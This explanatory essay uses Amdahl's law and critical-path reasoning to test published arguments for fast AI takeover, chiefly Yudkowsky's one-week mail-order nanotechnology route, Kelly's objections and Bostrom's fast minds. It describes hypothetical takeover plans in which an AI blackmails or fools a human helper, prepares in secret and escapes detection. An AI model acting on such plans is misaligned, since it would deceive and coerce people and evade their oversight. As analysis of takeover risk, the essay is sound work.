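# What faster thinking can shorten: assumptions in published arguments for rapid AI takeover

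## The share of a plan that faster thinking shortens

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of the world and people lose it. Some of the best-known writing on the subject, including work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes takeovers that could happen quickly, in some versions within days. One reason these writers give is that a machine could think thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain.

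Faster thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. A plan to take over the world would probably need laboratory work, machines that somebody has to build, or the cooperation of people who answer at their own pace. Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the effects of ever faster computing, that speed is relative, so nothing would change if everything sped up equally. How long a takeover takes in calendar time therefore depends on how much of the plan is thinking and how much is waiting.

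### A project with both in it

Suppose a household wants a new kitchen. They spend 20 days drawing the plan, comparing quotes and choosing the cabinets. The cabinet maker then needs 30 days and the fitters another 10, so the whole project takes 60 days.

If the household had a designer who thought a hundred times faster than anyone else, the 20 days of planning would shrink to about five hours, and the kitchen would be ready after a little more than 40 days. A designer who thought a million times faster would save less than five more hours.

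The thinking speed-up, *s*, is how many times faster than a human the AI does the thinking in a plan. In the kitchen example, the designer takes the AI's place and *s* is 100. The accelerable fraction, *a*, is the share of the plan's duration, measured at human working speed, that faster thinking shortens. In the kitchen, it is 20 days out of 60, or one third. The other 40 days are the remainder, the time the plan still takes however fast the planner thinks. If *T* is the original duration, the remainder is (1 − *a*) × *T*.

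The value of *a* depends on how many days faster thinking removes from the end date. When steps overlap, this can be far fewer than the number of days somebody spends thinking. Say the fitters may not start without a permit, the household applies for it on the first day, and the office takes 45 days. At human speed the permit causes no delay, because the cabinets don't arrive until day 50. With the fast designer the cabinets arrive on day 30, but the fitters have to wait until day 45 and finish on day 55. Planning fills a third of the original schedule, but doing it instantly saves only 5 days out of 60, so *a* is about 0.08.

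Project planners handle such cases by finding the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest and so sets the shortest time in which the plan can be finished. Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the method in the late 1950s. In the kitchen example, the critical path first runs through the planning and the cabinets, but it shifts to the permit office once the planning takes no time.

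The same idea applies inside a computer. Adding up a long list of numbers goes much faster with many processors, because each can add one pair and pass the result on. Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity does not split up this way, because each step depends on the one before. Sandberg calls the length of the critical path an "insurmountable problem-dependent barrier" to how fast a computer can solve a problem. He finds that people or the environment can also become the slow critical path. Software that depends on them may go a long time between failures, so testers wait a long time for bugs to show up. He adds that machinery responds sluggishly to a fast controller.

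### Amdahl's law

The rule that connects *a*, *s* and the total duration comes from an argument about computer design. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, was defending single-processor computers against proposals to build computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions in production runs went on "housekeeping", the management of data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut that share in half, but probably not to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors shared the rest of the work. The lower figure follows from halving 40% to 20%, because a task of which 20% cannot speed up can run at most five times faster.

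Amdahl's paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint remark, and others later put his argument into a formula. Applied to a plan instead of a computation, it reads:

new duration = *T* × [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*]

The first term in the brackets is the part of the plan that faster thinking does not shorten, and the second is the thinking, divided by the speed-up *s*. As *s* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so the whole plan can never speed up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Computing courses use the same formula with other letters. In *Moore's Law*, a page of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, *P* is the share of a program that can run in parallel, and the speed-up tends to 1/(1 − *P*) as the number of processors grows.

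The table gives the overall speed-up for four values of *a*, and the time a ten-year plan would then take.

| *a* | Speed-up, *s* = 100 | Speed-up, *s* = 1,000,000 | Cap, 1/(1 − *a*) | Ten-year plan, *s* = 100 | Ten-year plan, *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 5.05 years | 5.00 years |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 | 1.09 years | 1.00 year |
| 0.99 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 73 days | 37 days |
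| 0.999 | 91 | 999 | 1,000 | 40 days | 3.7 days |

Thinking is ten thousand times faster at the higher value of *s* than at the lower one. This makes the whole plan only about 1% faster if half of it is accelerable, and eleven times as fast if 99.9% of it is. Amdahl made the equivalent point about hardware, arguing that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

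For an AI to finish a ten-year human plan in one week, it would have to cut the duration from about 3,652 days to 7, or 0.0019 of the original. If thinking is infinitely fast, *a*/*s* is zero and only 1 − *a* is left in the brackets. Since 1 − *a* can be no larger than 0.0019, *a* must be at least about 0.998. This means that the work faster thinking cannot shorten must take no more than seven days in the original ten-year plan.

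A finite speed-up makes the requirement stricter. At *s* = 1,000, *a* must be at least 0.9991, because the thinking takes more than three and a half days and leaves less than three and a half for everything else. At *s* = 100, the plan misses the deadline whatever *a* is, because ten years of pure thought would take 37 days.

### What the law holds fixed

Amdahl's law takes the list of steps as given, which makes its use against AI arguments contentious, because a good thinker may be able to find a different list. In a caption printed with Amdahl's reprinted paper, Justin Rattner of Intel notes that the curves assume a fixed problem size, and that the sequential part becomes negligible when the problem grows with the machine. Sandberg likewise warns against underestimating what people gain by reformulating a problem, approximating it or "cheating" on the cases that matter. Amdahl himself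 conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another.

AI 2027 is a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve one another very fast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the forecasters' answer to the objection that bottlenecks would limit this speedup. They imagine an AI that is poor at carrying out experiments but far better than people at choosing them. If carrying out experiments takes half of a researcher's time and does not speed up at all, Amdahl's law caps the gain at a factor of two. The forecasters say the gain could exceed two because the AI would choose much better experiments. The essay replies that research consists of many different activities, that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each, and that not every bottleneck has a workaround.

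The forecasters are right that if three good experiments do the work of ten mediocre ones, there is less waiting. But that saving comes from needing fewer experiments, not directly from faster thinking. The revised plan has its own critical path and its own remainder that faster thinking can't shorten, so Amdahl's law also applies to it. A claim that a clever planner would avoid most of the waiting is therefore a claim about the size of that remainder, and it needs its own evidence. Defenders of fast takeover do make this claim. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants Amdahl's point with a comparison to a shopping trip, then argues that the limit matters less than it seems to.

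### The length of the wait

How quickly a takeover could happen depends more on the number of days that faster thinking can't shorten than on the fraction of the plan that it can. Suppose a plan takes ten days at human speed, one to design a part and nine for a workshop to make and ship it. Here *a* is only 0.1, and an infinitely fast designer would cut the plan to nine days, speeding it up by a factor of 1.1. Now suppose a plan would take people a century and is 99.9% accelerable. Infinitely fast thinking would speed it up a thousandfold, but it would still take 37 days, about four times as long as the first plan. Showing that a takeover plan would consist mostly of waiting therefore doesn't show that it would be slow.

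The fraction can also mislead in the other direction, because it depends on *T*, and nobody knows how long people would need to plan the conquest of the world. Suppose a factory takes two years to build, whoever designs it. If people would need eight years to design it, *a* is 0.8, and if they would need 1,998 years, *a* is 0.999. If faster thinking cut the design time to almost nothing, the factory would open after about two years in both cases. A takeover can therefore be slow even if almost all the work is thinking.

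Subjective time, which measures a period by how much thinking a fast mind does in it, raises a similar difficulty. For a mind with *s* = 1,000,000, a week spent waiting for a delivery contains about 19,000 subjective years. The extra thinking does not make the delivery arrive sooner, but it gives the mind ample opportunity to look for a shorter route to its goal and to prepare for what happens after the wait.

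### When an assumption counts as implicit

Arguments about takeover seldom give a figure for *a* or for the remainder, so readers have to work out the underlying assumptions, and critics often get them wrong. *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) starts from a useful distinction that Robert Ennis drew in 1982. "Used" assumptions are ones that a person made in forming an argument, while "needed" assumptions are ones that an analyst judges the argument to require if it is to be sound. *The Problem of Missing Premisses* lists Ennis's "gap-fillers" among the kinds of implicit assumption. These are unstated claims, either needed by the argument or used by the arguer, that make the conclusion follow from the stated premises.

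Inferring a used assumption from a writer's silence is risky. Delin and colleagues give the example of someone boiling an egg, who could be said to assume that the egg will not explode, that the stove will not catch fire, that neither will turn into a wombat, and so on without end. Nobody has all these propositions stored in their head. On Delin and colleagues' account, such an assumption is more like a limit on what the person considers. A writer who says nothing about delivery times may have judged them short or never thought about them, and the text would be the same either way.

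Helgesson (2002), in *What Is Implicit?*, uses two scales to judge whether an assumption is implicit in a text. The first is how strongly the assumption follows from the text, from strict logical implication, through the most plausible interpretation, down to implausible interpretations. The second is whether the author intended the assumption, would accept it or would reject it. Whatever follows logically from a text is implicit in it, even if the author would be unhappy to hear it. An implausible reading is never implicit, even if the author had it in mind. When several readings are about equally plausible, the author's intention can decide between them, but only if the text needs an interpretation at that point to be understandable. A novel that never mentions the colour of a character's pipe can be understood without it, so the colour remains open.

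Helgesson also concludes that a critic's objection carries weight only if it addresses the most reasonable interpretation of a text, or one of the most reasonable. If an interpretation is unreasonable and leads to absurd results, that is a reason to drop it.

Here, an implicit assumption is an unstated claim that a conclusion depends on. It is a property of the argument and implies nothing about what the author believed. An invented example is "An AI that thinks a million times faster than we do could do ten years of our work in five minutes." This conclusion depends on the unstated claim that the work involves almost no waiting. A critic who added that the writer thinks factories can be built in five minutes would be attributing a belief to the writer, and the attribution would be false if the sentence came from a passage about proving theorems.

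*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the AI 2027 forecasters' median estimates and gets well over a century of human research on the way to superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters fit this into a few years by assuming that AI speeds up research by factors that climb from 5 to 2,000. A speed-up of 2,000 is possible only if at most 0.05% of the work stays at human pace. The critic objected that some research activities would surely resist automation, and gave an example in the essay's comments. Suppose research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI barely helps with 10 of them. Those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up at most a hundredfold.

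The arithmetic is correct, but a defender replied that the forecast had already excluded this situation. One of its milestones, the "superhuman AI researcher", is by definition better than the best human researchers at the whole job, so no activity is left over that only people do well. The critic agreed to having misunderstood the milestones, and said so again in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, while still finding the highest speed-ups hard to believe. (The mistake was an understandable one. One of the forecasters accepted as fair a suggestion that they list which activities the milestones include.)

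The same defender granted that computing power was a different matter, because experiments on AI systems need computers, which are limited, and a researcher's brilliance does not make a training run finish sooner. The defender thought that choosing and running experiments better could make a fixed amount of computing more than 100 times as useful. That may be true, but it does not follow from Amdahl's law or from the definition of the milestone. The critic had attributed to the forecast an assumption it did not make, but the defender's reply revealed that the forecast's conclusion depends on this one, or something like it.

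### Four ways to leave the remainder out

If a text concludes that a takeover could take a week, the remainder must be a week or less. That much follows logically. Why the remainder is so short may stay open. Helgesson discusses a structure like this in a footnote: a story can imply that a car was either all black or all brown without implying either one. In the same way, an argument for a fast takeover can rest on the claim that one of several things keeps the waiting short, without committing itself to any of them. There are four main candidates:

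1. The plan has few physical steps. It consists mostly of thinking and of sending information over networks that already exist.
2. The plan has many physical steps, but they are very fast, because the machinery that carries them out works at something close to the AI's own pace.
3. Other people have already completed the physical steps before the clock starts. An online bookshop can deliver tomorrow because somebody built the warehouse years ago.
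4. The AI prepares in secret, and the stated duration leaves the preparation out. A burglary takes four minutes if the clock starts at the window, and a year and four minutes if the burglar first spent a year working for the alarm company.

Each of these requires different evidence. The first depends on whether anyone can take over the world with so little physical work, and the second depends on physics and engineering. The third depends on what people have built by the time the AI acts and who controls it, and the fourth depends on whether anyone would notice. An argument may also combine them, for example with a year of hidden preparation followed by very fast machinery.

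The list and the remainder test are this reference's own tools, and the following sections apply the test to each argument. The test sets the remainder to one week, three months and then two years, and checks which of the argument's conclusions still hold each time. These lengths are judgement calls. A week is about the shortest remainder claimed, three months leaves time for ordinary orders and some laboratory work, and two years is enough to build some kinds of factory. The next table shows how different the same remainders look as fractions.

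| Remainder | *a* if people would need 10 years | *a* if people would need 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| Three months | 0.975 | 0.9975 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The test separates conclusions that depend on a short remainder from those that don't, but it does not establish which remainder is correct. With a remainder of two years, the conclusion "an AI could eventually defeat us" may still hold, but "we would have no time to react" probably does not, unless nobody notices the plan during those two years. The test therefore has to record both the length of the remainder and how much of it people would be able to see.

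## Yudkowsky's one-week route to nanotechnology

One of the best-known timetables for a fast takeover is about a week long. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes how an AI with little more than an internet connection might obtain molecular nanotechnology. This is hypothetical machinery that builds things, including copies of itself, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. The route has five steps:

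1. The AI solves the protein folding problem. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into particular shapes, and the shape largely decides what a protein does. The AI has to work backwards, from the jobs it needs proteins for to the DNA sequences that will produce them. (DeepMind's AlphaFold, which made great progress on protein folding in 2020, works in the other direction, from sequence to shape.)
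2. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order and send them by courier. Many laboratories already offered this when Yudkowsky wrote, and some advertised a turnaround of 72 hours.
3. It finds somebody on the internet whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the parcels and mixing the contents.
4. The mixture forms a very primitive device that accepts instructions from outside, a little like a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins.
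5. The AI uses this device to build a better one, and that one to build a better one still, until it has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that this route could take about a week from when the AI first becomes able to solve protein folding. He offered it as an illustration, not a prediction. He wrote that it was only what he could think of himself, and that an AI with thousands of subjective years to spend might find a better way or might pay for a faster courier.

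### Thinking and waiting in the week

Most of the steps after the first consist of waiting for somebody or something.

| Step | What takes the time | Does faster thinking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the proteins | Thinking | Yes |
| Ordering and delivery | Laboratory work and transport, three days at best | No |
| Finding a helper | Writing messages, then waiting for a person to answer and act | Only the writing |
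| Making the first device | A person's work, then chemistry | No |
| Building better devices | Physical construction under the AI's control | Partly, and more as the devices get faster |

The delivery takes three of the seven days, leaving four for everything else. The AI can look for a helper while the laboratory works, so the search adds time only if it takes longer than the delivery.

If the thinking in this week would take a person ten years, an AI that thinks a million times faster would finish it in a little over five minutes and spend the other 167 hours and 55 minutes waiting. Doubling the AI's thinking speed would save less than three minutes. The accelerable fraction of the work that remains once the protein designs exist is therefore close to zero. Counting 50 years of human design work as part of the plan would raise *a* to 0.9996, but the AI would still need a week.

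Yudkowsky seems to have been well aware that this part of a takeover involves waiting, because he remarks that a week sounds fast to a human but is a vastly longer time for the AI. It would therefore be a mistake to object that he treats it as nearly pure thought. He says a millionfold speed-up gives the AI 19,500 years of subjective time in a week. The correct figure is about 19,200 years, and he may have counted 31 million seconds to a year instead of 31.6 million. The difference is less than 2% and doesn't affect the argument.

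The timetable does need a short wait for deliveries. The only duration Yudkowsky takes from the outside world is the 72-hour turnaround that some laboratories advertised. The rest of the week depends on assumptions that he leaves implicit and that do not follow from how fast the AI thinks. Two deliveries at most must be enough, since a third 72-hour wait would not fit in a week. The helper must also act promptly, and the first device must work well enough to build the next one.

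### More deliveries

New machinery seldom works on the first attempt, and engineers often can't plan the second until they have seen how the first failed. The next table keeps Yudkowsky's three-day delivery and the other four days, and changes only the number of deliveries that must happen one after another.

| Delivery rounds | Waiting for deliveries | Whole plan | Subjective time during deliveries, *s* = 1,000,000 |
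|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days | 7 days | 8,200 years |
| 5 | 15 days | 19 days | 41,000 years |
| 20 | 60 days | 64 days | 164,000 years |
| 100 | 300 days | 304 days | 821,000 years |

Even a hundred rounds would take less than a year, which is very fast for inventing a new kind of industry but much longer than a week. This estimate is still generous because it allows no time for the helper to do the work and report the result. If that added a day to each round, a hundred rounds would take more than 13 months.

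The AI could try to avoid repeated rounds by ordering many designs at once. If each design had a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, a dozen designs would give a 93% chance that at least one worked. A plan with five such stages would have about a 70% chance of finishing without repeating any of them. However, the designs might well all fail for the same reason, such as the AI misunderstanding some piece of chemistry, and then a dozen would be hardly better than one. Parallel orders also don't help when the AI needs the result of one order to design the next.

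More rounds would also make the plan easier to notice. Someone who mixes the contents of one odd parcel may not mention it, but someone who mixes a hundred over ten months has many chances to ask a question or tell a friend.

### Rapid infrastructure

The five steps are meant to give the AI what Yudkowsky calls rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at the AI's own pace. He compares acquiring it to breaking into a computer, where an intruder combines several minor weaknesses to gain full control. If one path is blocked, the AI looks for another. His main example of rapid infrastructure is molecular nanotechnology, because its basic operations are fast and it can grow exponentially by copying itself from atoms, a ready supply of identical parts.

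Rapid infrastructure shifts the plan's main delay from machinery to thinking. Sandberg's point that machinery responds slowly to a fast controller applies to the couriers and laboratories in the first week. If a robot arm takes a second to move, a controller that decides in a millionth of a second gains almost nothing over one that decides in a thousandth. If the arm moves in a millionth of a second, the slower controller holds it up, so faster thinking brings the end date forward and the accelerable fraction rises from almost zero to almost one.

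Yudkowsky says explicitly that once the AI has rapid infrastructure, further events happen on its timescale rather than a human one. His starkest conclusions are about this second phase, in which the AI could potentially rearrange the solar system unopposed and people would have lost before they finished thinking that they should act.

So the scenario does need a share close to one, but only after the week is over. The reason is the speed of the machinery. Evidence about how fast an AI can think has little bearing on whether such machinery is possible. That is a question for physicists and chemists, some of whom doubt that the diamond-like nanomachines in later versions of the scenario could work.

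### The two-day version

The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published an even shorter version in an essay, *Why Work Toward the Singularity*. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, quotes it in *Thinkism* (2008). In this version, a smarter-than-human AI takes over all the unused computing power on the internet within hours and learns to design artificial proteins in a few more. It sends rush orders to a dozen laboratories and receives the proteins two days later. When mixed, the proteins form a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

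The two and a half days here include the time spent thinking. If the thinking takes half a day, it makes up a fifth of the total, and an infinitely fast AI would save only those twelve hours. The structure is the same as in Yudkowsky's chapter, but with one day less for delivery and no time for a helper or for failed attempts.

The essay also gives a rough figure for how long people would take, which is unusual in this literature. It claims that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. If "hundreds" means 200, and the only other time needed is the two days of delivery, *a* is 0.99997. To fit 200 years of thinking into half a day by speed alone, the AI would have to think roughly 146,000 times faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, it would need 73 days. This version therefore depends much more on the speed of thought than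 the chapter does, because its timetable includes design work that would take humans centuries.

The figure of 0.99997 also depends on the premise, which Kelly attacks, that those centuries consist entirely of thought. If people spent half of them on experiments that had to be done one after another, *a* would be about 0.5, and even the fastest mind would need a hundred years unless it found a way around the experiments.

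### Experiments and the calendar

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that one only has to think about problems smartly enough to solve them. He accepts that people will probably build machines smarter than themselves, and that such machines will speed up science, but he objects that they will still lack data. Nobody can find out how a cell ages by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain the answer. Experiments on living things take, in Kelly's words, "years, or months, or at least days", and an AI cannot speed up the metabolism of the cell it is studying. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which somebody has to build. A computer model of a cell can run fast, but researchers have to check it against slower experiments on real cells.

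He concludes that there will be no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year after such an AI appears, and that readers can relax. In a later list of claims about AI, summarised in The New Atlantis, he says that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly's argument shows that faster thinking cannot remove all of the delay, but he never estimates how much would remain. "At least days" is compatible with Yudkowsky's week. His examples are also unusually slow. Testing whether a treatment prevents ageing requires waiting for an organism to age, whereas testing whether some molecules assemble into a larger structure may be quick. Kelly is more convincing about the number of rounds of experiments. If the AI lacks some of the data it needs, its first order is partly a guess, and it will have to learn from the results. Even a long delay would not justify relaxing, because an AI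 that needed five years to become dangerous would still become dangerous.

The most detailed reply is *Think Twice* (2013), an essay that defends the possibility of very fast progress. It grants that science needs experiments and lists four ways to spend less time on them: run each one faster, learn more from each one, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones.

The essay's example of parallel work is a robotic system that carries out 1,536 chemical tests at once. Such machines help greatly when researchers know what they want to test and have many candidates, but they don't shorten the individual test. If one test takes a day, 1,536 tests in parallel also take a day, and a project that needs ten such tests in sequence still takes ten days.

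Making experiments smaller can shorten them. *Think Twice* suggests that instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber, and do thousands of experiments in the time of one. This works if the chamber is small enough. Fall time grows with the square root of the height, so a drop of a hundredth of a millimetre is about 2,400 times faster than one from the top of the tower. But shrinking a tissue sample doesn't speed up its ageing in the same way. In response to Kelly's point about slow cells, the essay suggests that researchers might build chemical networks that imitate cell processes at higher speed, or might repair the damage of ageing without fully understanding it. Both may be possible, but researchers would still have to compare the networks with real cells and test the repairs in a trial.

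The choice of experiments matters most for a plan with many rounds. The essay proposes that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. If each experiment takes three days and they run in sequence, a thousand take more than eight years and ten take a month. If the proposal were true of the relevant chemistry, it would answer much of Kelly's case, but the support for it is indirect. *Think Twice* points out that people had lenses for thousands of years before they built microscopes, and that the ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons but apparently never thought of it. In such cases, people may have been missing an idea. But these examples were chosen with hindsight, and they don't show how often the obstacle is a missing idea rather than missing data.

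The essay's historical example of accelerated research is the Second World War, which produced jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years. It estimates that innovation ran at perhaps three or four times the peacetime rate, a factor it calls subjective. At four times the usual rate, a ten-year programme would still take two and a half years, far longer than a week. The wartime gain also came with a large increase in money and staff.

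Simulation could remove more of the waiting than any of the other methods. A reader of Kelly's republished essay points out that scientists already experiment on detailed digital models, and that such experiments are a kind of thinking. A good model therefore moves time from the remainder into the accelerable fraction. If it could replace 15 of 20 delivery rounds, the 64-day plan above would take 19 days. *Think Twice* expects an AI to simulate large systems using little computation, and to run them millions of times faster than the real thing. But it expects these simulations to run on "futuristic nanocomputers" that superintelligent AI has already built, so relying on them in a plan to obtain nanotechnology would be circular. *Think Twice* also concedes that the AI would need physical experiments to verify its models.

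Kelly argues that the outside world will often determine how fast an AI can make discoveries. The reply gives good reasons to think that this pace is less fixed than his examples suggest, because an AI could probably manage with fewer experiments, and could run many of them sooner or in parallel. It does not refute his points that some experiments must be done in sequence, each taking a certain amount of time, and that some need equipment nobody has built yet. *Think Twice* quotes the passage about the collider but does not specifically answer it.

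### Hanson on knowledge and manufacturing

The economist Robin Hanson had commented on Yudkowsky's August 2006 draft, and in late 2008 the two debated the subject in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly, which for Yudkowsky meant in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

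Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself and emerges when it can undercut most industries at once. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in reality. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed an audience the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools.

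If that is true of nanotechnology, much of the knowledge the AI needs comes from use, which takes calendar time. Yudkowsky could answer that an AI would generate the small insights itself, and some of his arguments in the debate support this. Computer chips perform billions of steps per second, while a neuron fires about a hundred times per second, so correctly designed software running on existing hardware might think much faster than people. He argues that a single mind that has read all the papers of a thousand scientists and can connect the contents directly would outperform those scientists talking to one another. He also suggests that people may be using their existing experimental data inefficiently.

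The first two arguments concern the speed and quality of thinking, which don't shorten a delivery. The third affects the remainder, because an AI that finds the answer in old data can skip an experiment. Yudkowsky didn't estimate how often this would happen. He expected jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds to make the path impossible to calculate, and made only qualitative predictions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to discussing the one-week scenario in the comments on Hanson's post *Whither Manufacturing?*, of 2 December 2008. Hanson recalled that in the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because processing was cheaper on big machines. They overlooked the trouble of sharing, and buyers preferred their own small computers even at a higher cost. Hanson was interested in what determines whether production is large and central or small and local, which matters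 for a scenario where a whole new industry starts in one place.

In the discussion that followed, Hanson remarked that it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why, pointing out that ribosomes are fairly general molecular factories that can copy themselves. Hanson replied that his point was how much intelligence the story requires. A week-old computer that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know enough to build a physically small industry more powerful than the rest of the world's.

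Yudkowsky has a good answer to the objection that the parcel is too small. Living cells prove that molecular machinery can start tiny and multiply. However, this does not settle how long the multiplying takes. To grow from a millionth of a gram to a million tonnes, the machinery has to double in mass about 60 times. This takes 20 hours if it doubles every 20 minutes, as some bacteria do in good conditions, two months if it doubles once a day, and two years and four months if it doubles every two weeks. Limited supplies of energy and raw materials might slow the later doublings. A million tonnes may also be far more than a takeover requires. But rapid infrastructure in Yudkowsky's sense requires large scale as well as speed, so the AI does not have it while the machinery is still growing slowly. His one-week timeline leaves at most a few days for the growth.

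Hanson's point about knowledge is harder to answer, and faster thinking alone would not be enough. Yudkowsky himself quotes the writer Vernor Vinge, who asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. The AI in the scenario has to be better at chemistry than people are, as well as faster. Yudkowsky expected such an AI, but the number of rounds then depends on how much better it is, which neither he nor Hanson had a way to measure.

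### The remainder test

In this scenario, the remainder is the time between the finished designs and working rapid infrastructure. If deliveries come every three days and the other four days are unchanged, three months allow 29 rounds and two years allow about 240. The longer settings can therefore represent an AI that has to learn by trial and error, machinery that multiplies slowly, or both. In the next table, "holds" means only that a remainder of that length doesn't undermine the conclusion.

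| Conclusion | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI could get from an internet connection to rapid infrastructure | Holds | Holds | Holds, if nobody stops it |
| People would have no chance to stop it on the way | Probably holds | Holds if the orders attract no attention | Fails, unless the AI can hide or protect the work |
| Once it had rapid infrastructure, people could not react in time | Holds | Holds | Holds |
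| The first AI to reach the necessary level decides the outcome | Holds if the next is more than a week behind | Holds if the next is more than three months behind | Holds if the next is more than two years behind |
| An AI that would do harm if it had unlimited power is badly designed | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Whether anyone could stop the AI on the way depends on what they would see. Hanson noted in the same discussion that if only three shipyards can build the best ships, it is enough to watch those three, but thousands of yards are much harder to watch. A plan that relies on a dozen specialised laboratories is like the first case, but the laboratories would have to know what to look for, and the purpose of a new protein isn't obvious. Two years of orders, deliveries and growing machinery would be much harder to keep secret than three months of orders, which could go unnoticed.

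The conclusion about the first AI matters most for Yudkowsky's advice. He describes a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. If so, it isn't enough for most developers to be careful, and he concludes that the first AI must be friendly. With a remainder of a week, a rival would have to be extremely close behind to make a difference. If the remainder were two years, a second and a third AI might well appear while the first was still waiting for results. That would not make people safe, since the first AI could use the time to obstruct the others, and the others might be hostile too. But the outcome would no longer depend on one mind, and people might have time to respond to what they saw.

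Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong about sharp jumps in intelligence. If they didn't happen, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly. That caveat covers slow growth in intelligence, but not slow construction after a sharp jump. An AI could become far more intelligent than people in an afternoon and then need two years to build anything. People would have those two years to respond, but their opponent would already be more intelligent than they were.

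Yudkowsky's design rule does not depend on a timetable. He recommends that engineers assume an AI will have absolute power, much as they build a bridge to carry more than the expected load. He considers an AI's design wrong if the AI would hurt people given magical abilities, even if it never gets them.

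## Bostrom's fast minds and his takeover scenario

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) repeats Yudkowsky's mail-order route to nanotechnology, but only in a text box, and the book's main argument does not depend on that timetable. Bostrom covers fast thought, the growth of an AI's intelligence and the seizure of power in separate chapters. This report also treats them separately, because the accelerable fraction, meaning the share of the time that faster thinking can shorten, can be close to one for fast thought but far below one for the seizure of power.

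Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a speed superintelligence. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than a person but need not be faster. He thinks speed helps most with long series of steps that must be done in order. He gives ten million as the ratio of a microprocessor's speed to a neuron's, but this compares components rather than finished thoughts, so it is not itself a value of *s*.

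### A thousand years of work in a day

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

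The arithmetic is correct. Eight hours at a million times human speed are eight million subjective hours, or about 913 years without a break. But the calculation divides all of the work by *s*, which is valid only if *a* is one. Bostrom makes this restriction explicit by writing "intellectual work", so the passage is correct, but it would be a mistake to apply the figure to other kinds of work. If a chemistry student needs three years of thinking and writing and one year of waiting for reactions, an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed needs a year and an afternoon. At a million times human speed, if 1% of a millennium's work consists of waiting, the work takes about ten years instead of one working day.

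In the same passage, Bostrom says that outside events would seem to happen in slow motion to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. In his example, a friend drops a teacup, and the mind watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. The fall would actually last about 75 minutes for the mind, since a cup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. Bostrom doesn't discuss how long the replacement takes to arrive. If delivery takes two days, the mind waits about 55 subjective years.

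| Event | Calendar time | Subjective time, *s* = 10,000 | Subjective time, *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 75 minutes | 5 days |
| Somebody answers an email | 1 hour | 14 months | 114 years |
| A parcel arrives | 2 days | 55 years | 5,500 years |
| Builders finish a factory | 2 years | 20,000 years | 2 million years |

Waits this long would give the mind a strong reason to look for ways around them. The online material for If Anyone Builds It, which also uses a factor of 10,000, argues that a civilisation of such minds would notice that it was mostly waiting for experiments and would work on shortening them.

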